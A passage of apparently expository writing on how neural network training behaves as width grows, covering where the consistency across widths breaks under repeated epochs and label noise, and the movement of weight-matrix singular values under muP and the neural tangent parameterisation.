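Repeated passes over the same data also break the agreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many epochs on 200,000 images, test performance converged but training losses did not, even at the largest widths they tried. The training losses were close to zero, so small absolute differences were large relative ones. When they replaced half the labels of a smaller dataset with noise, the networks clearly overfitted, and wider networks no longer always did better.

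Lauditi and colleagues made a more detailed comparison by following the singular values of a hidden layer's weight matrix in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most stayed within the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of the initial weights, but a few left it during training and moved in much the same way at widths of 256 and 2,048. In deep linear networks, the movement of these outlying singular values was far more consistent across widths in muP than in the neural tangent parameterisation.

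This picture fails for tasks with many outputs, such as ImageNet classification and language modelling. There, training reshapes the whole distribution of singular values instead of moving a few outside it. In a simplified linear model with the number of outputs proportional to the width, Lauditi and colleagues found that the edge of the distribution still converges as the width grows.
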